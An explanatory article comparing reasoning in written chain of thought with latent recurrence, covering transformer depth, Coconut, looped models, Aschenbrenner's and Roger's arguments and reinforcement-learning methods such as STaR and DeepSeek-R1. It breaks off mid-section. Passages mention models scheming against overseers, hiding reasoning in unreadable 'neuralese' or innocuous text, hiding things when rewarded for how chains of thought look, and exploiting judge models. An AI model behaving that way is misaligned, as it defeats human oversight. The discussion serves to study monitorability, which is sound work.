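# Chain-of-Thought as a Route to AGI, and Whether Internal Recurrence Would Use Less Compute

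## What is the difference between reasoning in text and reasoning inside the model?

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought (CoT), and the model takes each piece back in as input as it writes. A model can also work through many steps in its internal numbers without producing readable text, which researchers call latent reasoning. Every language model does a little of this, and the dispute is about designs that would allow much more. Some argue that reasoning in text will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, even though latent reasoning could do the same work with far less computation. The choice also affects oversight, because people can read a chain of thought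 but not a list of several thousand numbers.

Both methods use the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They differ in where the result of each step goes next.

### One token through a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (2025) describes the cycle for general readers. It begins when software splits a prompt into tokens. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model has 100 layers. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers learned for that token in training, and the embeddings enter the first layer.

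A layer has two parts. The attention part mixes information from earlier positions in the text into each position, and the feed-forward part then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The layer outputs a hidden state for each position, a list of numbers as long as the embedding, which goes to the next layer. After the top layer, the model turns the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one token, which is called sampling. One run from the bottom layer to the top is a forward pass, and it yields one token. The software appends that token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end.

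To generate the next token, the model runs only the newest token through its layers and reuses stored results for the earlier ones. The attention part of each layer computes two vectors for each position, a key and a value. The keys determine how much weight an earlier position gets, and the values are the content that attention mixes in. The software stores both in the KV cache.

### Why the depth of a forward pass is fixed

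A 100-layer model runs 100 layers per token, whether the token is a comma or the last line of a proof. The KV cache may look like a way round this, since so much earlier work stays in it. But a layer can only use stored results from the layers beneath it, a restriction that Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, identified as a weakness of the design. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write it as a set. When the model computes layer ℓ at position t, the earlier states within reach are

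{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ}

Information therefore moves up at least one layer whenever it moves to a later position. *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) describes information as moving vertically and diagonally through the model, never horizontally. Attention can reach a token 5,000 places back in a single layer, so the number of layers limits these moves, not the distance in the text.

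Suppose a 100-layer model has worked out an intermediate result at layer 60 of some position. Later positions can use that result only from layer 61 upwards, which leaves them 40 layers. If the next part of the problem takes 50 layers, no later position can finish it from the stored result, and a position that redoes the calculation from the start won't have the result until layer 60 either. An ordinary transformer can return a result to the first layer only by sampling it as a token. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, the model can write 340 for 17 × 20. The embedding of that token then enters layer 1, and all 100 layers are available for the next step. The model can then write 68 for 17 × 4 and add the two to get 408. A model of this size could no doubt multiply 17 by 24 without writing out the steps, but the same limit applies to any problem with enough dependent steps.

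A 100-layer model that answers at once can run at most 100 layer-steps in sequence, each using the result of the one before. If it writes 1,000 tokens, each pass can build on the last, so the sequence can reach 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 layer-steps. With L layers and T tokens, the maximum sequence length is proportional to L × T. However, the model can still run no more than 100 layer-steps in sequence between one written token and the next.

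These figures are upper limits, because a layer-step is much smaller than what a person would call a step of reasoning, and many tokens in a chain of thought are there only for grammar. Layers also vary in how much they do, so *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact count of the longest sequential computation that does not pass through readable text.

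Designers accept the restriction because it makes training fast. During training, the whole text is already available, so the hardware can run layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2, and so on. If layer 1 at the second position needed the output of layer 100 at the first, the second position would have to wait for the first. When the model generates text, it has to go token by token anyway, so the restriction brings no benefit at that stage, as Wang and colleagues point out.

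### Three ways to continue without writing

The most direct alternative to reasoning in text is to skip sampling. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta did this in 2024 with Coconut, a system built from GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model. Coconut feeds the model's top hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a written token's embedding. This returned hidden state is called a continuous thought.

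```
top hidden state → bottom layer at the next position → all layers
→ new top hidden state → ... → written answer
```

The state passes through every layer on each round trip, and the model writes no text until the end. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) calculate in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that 1,000 continuous thoughts multiply the depth of unwritten reasoning by 1,000, so the 100-layer model would run through 100,000 layer-steps before writing anything. The architecture doesn't limit the number of round trips, but Quanta Magazine reports that Hao's team limited how many Coconut could make before it had to produce tokens.

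A looped transformer stays at one position and runs the same layers several times before it writes the next token.

```
bottom layer → ... → last looped layer → back to the first looped layer
→ ... (k times in all) → written token
```

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, uses the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026. It runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications per token. Other designs loop only the middle layers. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model with two layers at the bottom, four in a repeatable core and two at the top. Looping the core 32 times gives 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layer applications per token.

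Looping multiplies the number of layer-steps a model can run before writing a token by a known number. Four loops of a full 100-layer stack give 400 layer-steps, after which the model must write a token. In this respect, a looped model resembles an ordinary model with more layers, since 60 layers run twice are as deep as 120 run once.

The limit holds only while each loop keeps its own entries in the KV cache. Huginn can also run with a smaller cache in which, for example, the 17th loop overwrites what the first loop stored. A later token, on its first loop, then uses a state that an earlier token reached on its 17th. The computation can therefore continue through more loops without passing through text. Geiping and colleagues note that this makes the computation deeper than the loop count, and Sheffield and colleagues conclude that unwritten depth in such a model grows in line with the number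 of tokens. A developer who discloses the number of loops but not whether they share a cache has therefore left out something important. It is less clear whether cache sharing is attractive in practice. It did not hurt Huginn's performance on a conversation test, but according to Raschka, the Nanbeige team got a worse model from it and released the version with separate caches.

With recurrence across tokens, the model still writes text, but it also passes the top hidden state at each position to the bottom of the model at the next position, along with the token it just wrote.

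```
top hidden state + written token → bottom layer at the next position
→ all layers → new top hidden state + next written token → ...
```

Fan and colleagues tried an early form in 2020, in which the lowest layer at each new position could use the highest-level states of earlier positions. Wang and colleagues blend the previous top hidden state with the embedding of the new token. A later design, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), also passes on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts inside each layer.

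Such a model still produces a token at every step, so its transcript looks like any other. Wang and colleagues state that the longest chain over the whole text is proportional to L × T with or without the extra channel. The channel increases how much of that chain can happen without being written as text. In an ordinary transformer, at most 100 layer-steps in a row can go unwritten, while in this model all 100,000 can.

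The recurrent neural networks that preceded transformers also carried a hidden state along the text. They overwrote it at each word, whereas the newer designs also keep the past in the KV cache. Where the state re-enters the model affects the longest chain of steps the model can take without writing any out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if each layer passes a state to the same layer at the next position, this chain grows with layers plus tokens, to about 1,100 steps in the running example. If the state instead returns from the top layer to the bottom, the chain grows with layers times tokens.

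| Method | Text along the way | Longest unwritten chain, 100 layers and 1,000 positions | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Every position | 100 | Yes |
| Looped transformer, 4 loops, separate caches | Every position | 400 | Yes |
| Looped transformer, cache shared across loops | Every position | Grows with the number of tokens | No |
| Continuous thoughts | None until the answer | 100,000 | No |
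| Recurrence across tokens | Every position | 100,000 | No |

These methods can also be compared by how much information each step passes to the next. A token drawn from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, while a hidden state of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 64,000 bits. In a comment on Arike's article, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that this comparison leaves out the KV cache. Each written token also adds a large set of keys and values to the cache, so a model can write out a long list of intermediate results and later find the one it needs. A looped model at a single position has to fit all its intermediate results into one state of fixed size. nostalgebraist called the argument "hand-wavey", and it seems to apply mainly to loops, since a continuous thought takes up its own position and leaves cache entries just as a token does.

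### What "efficient" can mean

The claim that latent reasoning is more efficient may mean that it needs less arithmetic, produces an answer sooner, or requires chips to move less data. A method can improve one of these and worsen another.

Arithmetic is the easiest to estimate. Researchers count it in FLOPs, single operations such as one addition or one multiplication. Nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, sit in matrices that multiply the hidden state, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass therefore costs about 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of active parameters. The word "active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. In a looped model, a parameter counts once for every loop. Huginn stores 3.5 billion parameters, but at its highest loop settings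 it computes as much as an ordinary model of 50 billion, or roughly 100 billion FLOPs per token where the stored size would suggest 7 billion. (The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with all earlier ones, which becomes substantial in very long texts.)

By the same count, recurrence across tokens adds little arithmetic when the model runs. Wang and colleagues' blending step uses two square matrices as wide as the hidden state. A typical layer holds the equivalent of about twelve such matrices, so the step adds about 0.17% to a 100-layer model. Wang and colleagues estimate the increase at below 1%.

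Delay depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. A 100-layer model with 100 billion parameters, all active, needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to read a 1,000-token prompt and about the same to write 1,000 tokens, but the writing takes far longer. The hardware can process all the prompt tokens in parallel in one pass through the 100 layers, because they are available at the start, while the model has to finish each written token before starting the next. Extra chips help only up to a point, because the longest chain of dependent steps sets a minimum time even with unlimited processors.

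Memory traffic often limits how fast a model runs. A chip must fetch each parameter from memory before multiplying by it, and the fetch can take longer than the multiplication. At one byte per parameter, writing one token for one user with the model above requires fetching 100 gigabytes, and writing 1,000 tokens requires 100 terabytes. When the model reads a 1,000-token prompt, one fetch of the parameters can serve all 1,000 positions. Companies reduce the fetching per token by processing many users' requests together, so that each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. This helps less with the KV cache, because each conversation mostly has its own, and it grows with every token.

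Raschka calculates that running Nanbeige's 22 layers twice needs as much arithmetic and KV cache as a 44-layer model, but only as much parameter storage as a 22-layer one. The smaller storage doesn't necessarily reduce memory traffic, because the chip has to fetch the shared parameters again for the second loop unless they fit in its small, fast on-chip memory. Geiping and colleagues claim that looping also reduces the data exchanged between chips during training, because a looped model does more arithmetic per parameter.

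## Why did some expect models that reason in text to reach AGI first?

The expectation is best known from *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Aschenbrenner (2024) thought developers might well "bootstrap our way to human-level or somewhat-superhuman AGI" with models that reason in English tokens. But he thought tokens could not be the most efficient medium for reasoning, and that some method using internal states had to be much better. He expected AI systems to switch to such a method during an "intelligence explosion", a period after AGI in which automated researchers improve AI very quickly.

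Aschenbrenner called it "quite plausible" that developers would reach AGI with models that reason in text, but he wrote that models at the end of the intelligence explosion would "almost certainly" not do so. He gave no figure for how much compute internal reasoning would save. Both claims come from his chapter on safety. He wanted developers to keep the chain of thought readable for as long as they could, because it gives overseers a chance to notice that a model is scheming against them.

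The first chapter gives his reasons for thinking that text could get so far. He defines AGI there as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and calls it "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens before it got stuck or went off course. To convert tokens into working time, he assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

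| Tokens of reasoning | Working time for a person | Increase over GPT-4 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 100 times |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times |

To estimate the benefit of longer reasoning, Aschenbrenner used a result from the board game Hex. Jones found in 2021 that about 16 times more compute during play improved a system as much as 10 times more compute in training. If language models followed the same rule, 10,000 times more reasoning would help about as much as 1,000 times more training, which Aschenbrenner compared to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That assumption is very uncertain, because most intellectual work lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of Hex.

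### The argument in four premises

Aschenbrenner didn't set out his argument step by step. With some help from an earlier post by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, it comes to this:

1. Human writing contains a great deal of worked reasoning, so a model that has learned to predict it can already reason in text to some extent.
2. Writing out steps works with existing transformers and existing ways of training them.
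3. A model that reasons for longer can do harder work, eventually including the work that defines AGI.
4. Companies will build on the first method that works, even if a better one is possible.

Therefore the first AGI will probably reason in text.

In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, Roger (2023) argued that a model gets far more information from predicting human text than from reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and is rewarded when it succeeds. A model trained to predict text can already use English, and every step it writes resembles its training data. A model that passed hidden states to itself would have to develop new internal mechanisms for producing and using them. Roger expected reinforcement learning to struggle with this, because such mechanisms would help only over thousands of steps and the rewards for developing them would be very sparse.

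Roger also argued that sampling a token does more than lose information, because it makes the model select what matters, drop the noise and commit to one line of reasoning. He supported this mostly by analogy with human thought, which seemed to him to come in discrete pieces. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and that transferring hidden states directly might work better.

There was less doubt in 2024 that written reasoning steps worked with existing models. Researchers had first achieved large gains just by prompting models to reason step by step. Aschenbrenner estimated that this helped on mathematics and reasoning problems as much as using more than 10 times the compute. He called such improvements "unhobbling" because they let a model use abilities it already has.

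The argument is most likely to fail at its premise about longer reasoning. Roger supported the premise by calculating that even if only one written token in ten helps, generating 4,000 tokens still gives a model 400 times more sequential steps than reading 4,000 tokens. But a model may not use the extra steps well, and by 2023 Roger had seen no convincing case of a language model doing well on tasks that take an experienced person more than a minute of sequential thought. Aschenbrenner's explanation was that the internet has very little text recording someone's complete train of thought over a month of work, so a model can't learn to plan and correct itself over such a period by imitation alone. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach it. Developers have since made reinforcement learning the main way of training models to reason, with results far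 beyond those either man had seen when he wrote.

Under the fourth premise, a company racing its competitors will adopt written reasoning because it is available, but will drop it once recurrence gives better results for the money. The argument therefore holds only if models that reason in text reach AGI before that happens. The longer AGI takes, the more time researchers have to make recurrence practical. Aschenbrenner could treat text as the likely winner partly because he thought AGI might be only three years away. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this timeline rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

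Companies might also keep reasoning in text so that people can monitor it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, recommends that developers consider how their design decisions affect people's ability to do this. If developers gave this enough weight, they could keep using written reasoning even after it lost its technical advantage. But the recommendation is not binding, and a company that follows it is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't.

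### What "bootstrap" can mean

Aschenbrenner's word "bootstrap" covers several processes, and they have different consequences for how long text remains useful.

In one sense, human text gives a model a starting skill that further training improves. Aschenbrenner's example is AlphaGo, which first learned Go by imitating expert human games, then played millions of games against itself until it could beat the world's best players. He thought language models needed an equivalent of self-play, both because companies were running out of training text and because imitation alone would not take models beyond human ability. The human games did not determine how AlphaGo later played. By the same reasoning, a model could start with English and end up reasoning in some other way, as long as each change along the way earned it more reward.

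"Bootstrap" can also mean training a model's successor on the model's own reasoning. Aschenbrenner compared ordinary training to skimming a mathematics textbook. A student who wants to understand the book reads a few pages, thinks them over, tries the exercises, fails and tries again. Aschenbrenner hoped that models could also work through problems this way and then train on the results, so that what they had worked out would become part of their parameters.

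This process works better with text. People or software can check written solutions and discard the wrong ones, and a new model can learn from the rest even if its architecture is different. Recorded hidden states are much harder to reuse, because they are meaningful only to the model that produced them or a very similar one.

The third sense concerns research. Models that reason in text might become good enough to do AI research, and might then find a better architecture to replace themselves. Aschenbrenner imagined automated researchers, equivalent to 100 million human ones, making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At the rate he estimated for 2024, a decade of progress would cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 100,000. He expected the resulting architectures to be completely different from today's. The automated researchers would have to make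 recurrence train well at large scale, but they would not have to invent it, since people had been building recurrent designs for years before he wrote.

The research sense of "bootstrap" requires only that text-based models be useful enough to speed up work on their replacement. Someone can accept it without believing that these models will reach AGI themselves.

### Roger's estimate and his test

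In 2023, Roger proposed a related set of hypotheses, which he called "translucent thoughts". They were that the first AGIs would have language models at their core, that no single forward pass could produce an effective plan to defeat humanity, and that the models would solve complex tasks by writing English. He gave about a 20% chance that the hypotheses were true if AGI, which he defined as a system able to automate all cognitive tasks, arrived before 2030.

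The 20% is Roger's probability that all three hypotheses are true. The one about plans to defeat humanity doesn't affect whether models that reason in text reach AGI first. Roger's probability that the other two are both true must therefore be at least 20%, and could be much higher.

Roger's argument about a single forward pass depends on the fixed depth of a transformer. Extrapolating from existing models, he estimated that a transformer trained with 10³³ FLOPs would have about 2,000 layers, and he doubted that anyone could train a deeper one before 2030. He called the estimate "highly speculative". He noted that a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so a person who spends a few minutes on a complicated plan takes more than 100,000 sequential steps. On these figures, a model would have to write something down long before it had finished planning. Roger acknowledged that new architectures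 with more internal steps could overturn this conclusion, and that trained networks might need fewer steps than a brain.

"Reasoning in text" is too vague a phrase to bet on, so Roger wrote a more exact definition for a prediction market. In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, he asks about the first publicly announced AI system that makes AI progress 30 times faster, so that AI companies achieve in 10 days what would otherwise take 300. Such a system primarily uses text if it meets two conditions:

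- While it works out an answer, information never passes through more than 100,000 operations in sequence without going through words or parts of words that at least some people can make sense of.
- It performs at least 1 million operations in sequence to produce the answer.

Roger counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications. Each transformer layer has four, two in attention and two in the feed-forward part, so a forward pass of GPT-3 has about 400. If GPT-3 writes 10,000 tokens, it performs about 4 million operations in sequence, with never more than about 400 between one token and the next, so it meets both conditions.

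The limit of 100,000 operations leaves room for a lot of latent reasoning. The 100-layer model from the previous section performs 400 operations per pass, so it could run 250 continuous thoughts in a row before it broke the limit. A looped version with separate caches, running all its layers four times, would perform 1,600 operations per token and would easily count as using text. A model with recurrence across tokens would break the limit after about 250 tokens, even though it writes one at every step. In effect, Roger's test allows a fixed number of loops and excludes designs in which unwritten reasoning can grow with the length of the answer.

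Roger requires only that the words make sense to someone, so they also don't have to accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Sheffield and colleagues later proposed a different standard for a readable step, which requires the part of the model that produces the text to have started from pretraining, when a model learns to predict existing text.

The prediction market *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* stood at 47% in a copy from December 2025. Few people had traded in it, so the figure shows little more than that a handful of forecasters saw the question as open.

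### An earlier switch in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) forecasts an earlier switch than Aschenbrenner expected. It is a detailed fictional account of a company called OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI systems that can speed up AI research. By the middle of 2027, these systems have made the company's progress 10 times faster.

One of the breakthroughs in the story is neuralese, an informal name for long chains of latent reasoning that people cannot read. The post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes the passage that explains it. OpenBrain's model passes its hidden states back to its early layers, and these states could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a token. The model also stores its long-term memory as vectors, where older systems kept written notes. To follow its reasoning, researchers have to ask it for a summary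 or try to interpret the vectors.

As far as Kokotajlo and colleagues knew, no leading company was using internal recurrence in 2025. They guessed that this was because the improvement in performance was too small to make up for the loss of parallel training. They forecast that by April 2027, which is still in the future, research would have reduced the loss in training efficiency and increased the gain in performance.

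This timing affects Aschenbrenner's argument. In *AI 2027*, models that reason in text help with the research, and neuralese arrives before OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher. Most of the progress in AI development relies on reasoning in text, but the most capable system no longer depends on it. Whether models that reason in text reach AGI first in this story depends on how capable a system must be to count as AGI.

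Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that companies might not use neuralese, and might instead train models to reason in artificial languages that are more efficient than English and hard for people to follow. Companies might also train chains of thought to look good, which could teach models to pass messages in text that seemed harmless. They also accepted that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still think in mostly honest English, which would make their story "importantly different and more optimistic".

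According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but his median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. A later date for AGI would leave more time for neuralese to be developed first.

### Whether language models can get there at all

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, does not regard large language models as a viable path to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. Aschenbrenner, Roger and Kokotajlo all assume that they are. One of LeCun's long-standing reasons is that people learn much of what they know about the physical world by seeing and acting, and never write it down.

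Aschenbrenner replied by pointing to LeCun's 2022 prediction that even a "GPT-5000" would be unable to reason about physical interactions with the real world. In Aschenbrenner's view, GPT-4 could plainly do so a year later. This counts against the claim that text contains too little about the physical world for a model to learn from. It doesn't settle whether language models can match people at everything, because LeCun may have chosen a bad example of a real limit.

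LeCun's objection is also little help in choosing between written reasoning and recurrence within a language model. Coconut and Huginn learned from text too, so if text lacks some necessary knowledge, they also lack it. LeCun favours systems that predict and plan in internal representations, but he wants them to learn those representations from video and other sensory data.

Even if LeCun is right, Aschenbrenner has another answer. He argued that AI systems need to automate only AI research, which people do entirely on computers, and that robotics and other difficult areas could come later. If language models can do that research, they might discover whatever architecture LeCun thinks is missing.

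### Thought without language

A different objection comes from neuroscience. If people don't think in language, it may seem odd to expect machines to reach human ability by reasoning in it. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that people don't need language to think. Some people who lose almost all their language after brain damage can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out causes and effects. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that process language are largely inactive during many kinds of reasoning.

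Some philosophers and psychologists would separate the two less sharply. José Luis Bermúdez holds that people need inner speech to think about their own thoughts, a view that Bernués and Jorba (2025) examine critically in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*. People think about their own thoughts when they check their reasoning for mistakes, which is also one of the main things models do in a chain of thought. Others think the mind uses a code of its own. Sablé-Meyer, in *Dissecting the Language of Thought Hypothesis across Marr's Levels*, describes the hypothesis that mental representations resemble computer programs, which people can build from parts and recombine without using any spoken language.

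The brain evidence supports the claim that reasoning doesn't require words well, but it is a much weaker guide to which kind of AI will arrive first, because language models, unlike brains, learn to reason by predicting trillions of written tokens. It also doesn't show that a model would save compute by leaving words out.

People also rely heavily on writing when a problem gets long. Most can multiply 17 by 24 in their heads with some effort, but with two six-digit numbers, most would write down the intermediate results because they can't hold them all in memory. Mathematicians do the same with notation that took centuries to develop. Aschenbrenner used this comparison to explain why a chain of thought helps so much. Kokotajlo and colleagues used a similar one to argue that relying on text slows a model down. They compared a language model to a person with short-term memory loss, who has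 to keep writing thoughts down to know what is going on a few minutes later and would work much faster with a normal memory.

Both comparisons are partly right. A person can think for several minutes between notes, while an ordinary transformer has to produce a token after every pass through its layers. But people with normal memories still take notes, which suggests that written steps would still be useful to a model that could do more unwritten work between them.

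## How do models learn to reason in text, and how far has it taken them?

To train a pretrained model to reason in text, developers let it practise on problems whose answers a program can check. The practice repeats a cycle:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer, such as a question from a mathematics competition.
2. It writes several attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The attempts differ because sampling is random.
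3. A program compares each final answer with the known one.
4. The training software changes the parameters so that successful attempts become more likely. Most recent methods also make failed attempts less likely.
5. The updated model writes the next round of attempts.

Nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy, and the program checks only the final answer, so the model can adopt any style of reasoning that leads to correct answers more often. Researchers developed this cycle in stages, starting with methods that required worked solutions.

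### From scratchpads to STaR

In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write the intermediate steps of a calculation in a "scratchpad" before giving the result. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that these models were perfect at the kind of arithmetic they had trained on and also did well on problems outside that range. Models trained to answer directly could do neither. The drawback was that every training example had to include the steps. A program can write them for addition, but in most subjects people would have to.

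Jason Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a large model will write useful reasoning steps without any extra training if its prompt contains a few worked examples, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. But models prompted this way usually did much worse than models trained on a large set of answers.

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) turned a few worked examples into a large training set. Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and had it write reasoning and an answer for thousands of questions. They threw away every attempt with a wrong answer and trained the original GPT-J on the rest. The new model then wrote the next batch of attempts, and they repeated this until the scores stopped improving.

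The model learned nothing from problems it never solved, so progress eventually stalled. For those problems, the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model write reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model on that reasoning, as if it had solved the problems unaided.

STaR approximates a standard method from reinforcement learning, the policy gradient. Suppose the model answers question x with reasoning r and answer ŷ, and the correct answer is y. The parameters move in the direction given by the average, over many attempts, of

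1[ŷ = y] × ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second is the direction that makes this attempt more likely. Wrong attempts therefore add nothing to the average, just as when STaR discards them.

The table shows GPT-J's scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

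| Method, all with GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a direct answer | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Prompt for reasoning first | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after training only on answers, so reasoning in text made up for most of the difference in size. The GSM8K scores remained low.

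Zelikman and colleagues also found that the method works only if the model can already solve some problems, since otherwise it has nothing to learn from. GPT-2 could not get started even on addition. The filter also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and on questions with five options, guessing alone is right about 20% of the time.

### RLSlow and o1

OpenAI took up the same idea with much more compute. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that mid-2023 results from a project called RLSlow convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought.

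OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Its system card said the o1 models were trained "with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought" (OpenAI, 2024), but OpenAI didn't publish enough detail for others to repeat the method. In a talk the next month, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three of its researchers described how o1 had learned to break problems into smaller steps and correct its own errors. The improvement was uneven, and according to Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, o1 was about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ARC-AGI puzzles and on a set of coding challenges.

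OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users. Pachocki writes that the main reason was to avoid pressure to supervise it, because a model that earns rewards for how its reasoning looks has an incentive to hide things there. (A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training on it.)

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full method for training a reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek first produced R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to this base model, without first training it on worked solutions. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

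DeepSeek scored each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, a rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An attempt's score, or advantage, is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is the attempt's own reward. Suppose the model makes four attempts at 17 × 24 and only one of them ends in 408. Leaving aside the reward for format, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

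| Correct attempts out of 4 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts for more than a routine one. DeepSeek used groups of 16 attempts, and if only one succeeds, it gets +3.87. When all the attempts succeed or all fail, they score the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

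The software then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It limits how much one update can change the model, and a small penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

An older rule, PPO, uses a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial answer. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise what it wrote earlier. GRPO avoids the problem by giving the whole attempt one score. A false start that the model later corrects gets the same credit as the correction, which may partly explain why false starts survive training.

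On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7%. The average human competitor scores far lower.

R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer, although no reward depended on length. At step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. This fairly directly supports the premise that longer reasoning lets a model do harder work, at least in mathematics. R1-Zero also started to recheck its steps and try alternatives, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

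R1-Zero did not learn all this from scratch. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had already seen many examples of reasoning. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the released model, R1, easier to read, DeepSeek first trained it on several thousand examples in a conversational style that people had helped write and check. It then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance, so a company has some incentive to reward only correct answers and let the text drift away from ordinary English.

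| Test | R1-Zero | After the first readable stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile) | 80.4 | 84.5 | 96.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 43.2% | 39.6% | 49.2% |

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the early fall on AIME to the small number of readable examples. Later training more than reversed the fall, but the final model still did worse than R1-Zero on the science questions.

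DeepSeek's model improved less at software engineering than at contest programming because each test took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of the training set because a program couldn't reliably check them. For writing and other open-ended tasks, it used a second model as the judge, but only for the last few hundred steps, because models learn to exploit such judges. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the dependence on checkable tasks a fundamental constraint of this kind of training. In 2026, Pachocki wrote that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

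### Does the training add ability?

This kind of reinforcement learning might teach models to solve new problems, or it might only make them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. The best-known evidence that it only adds reliability comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared trained models with their base models on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

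pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

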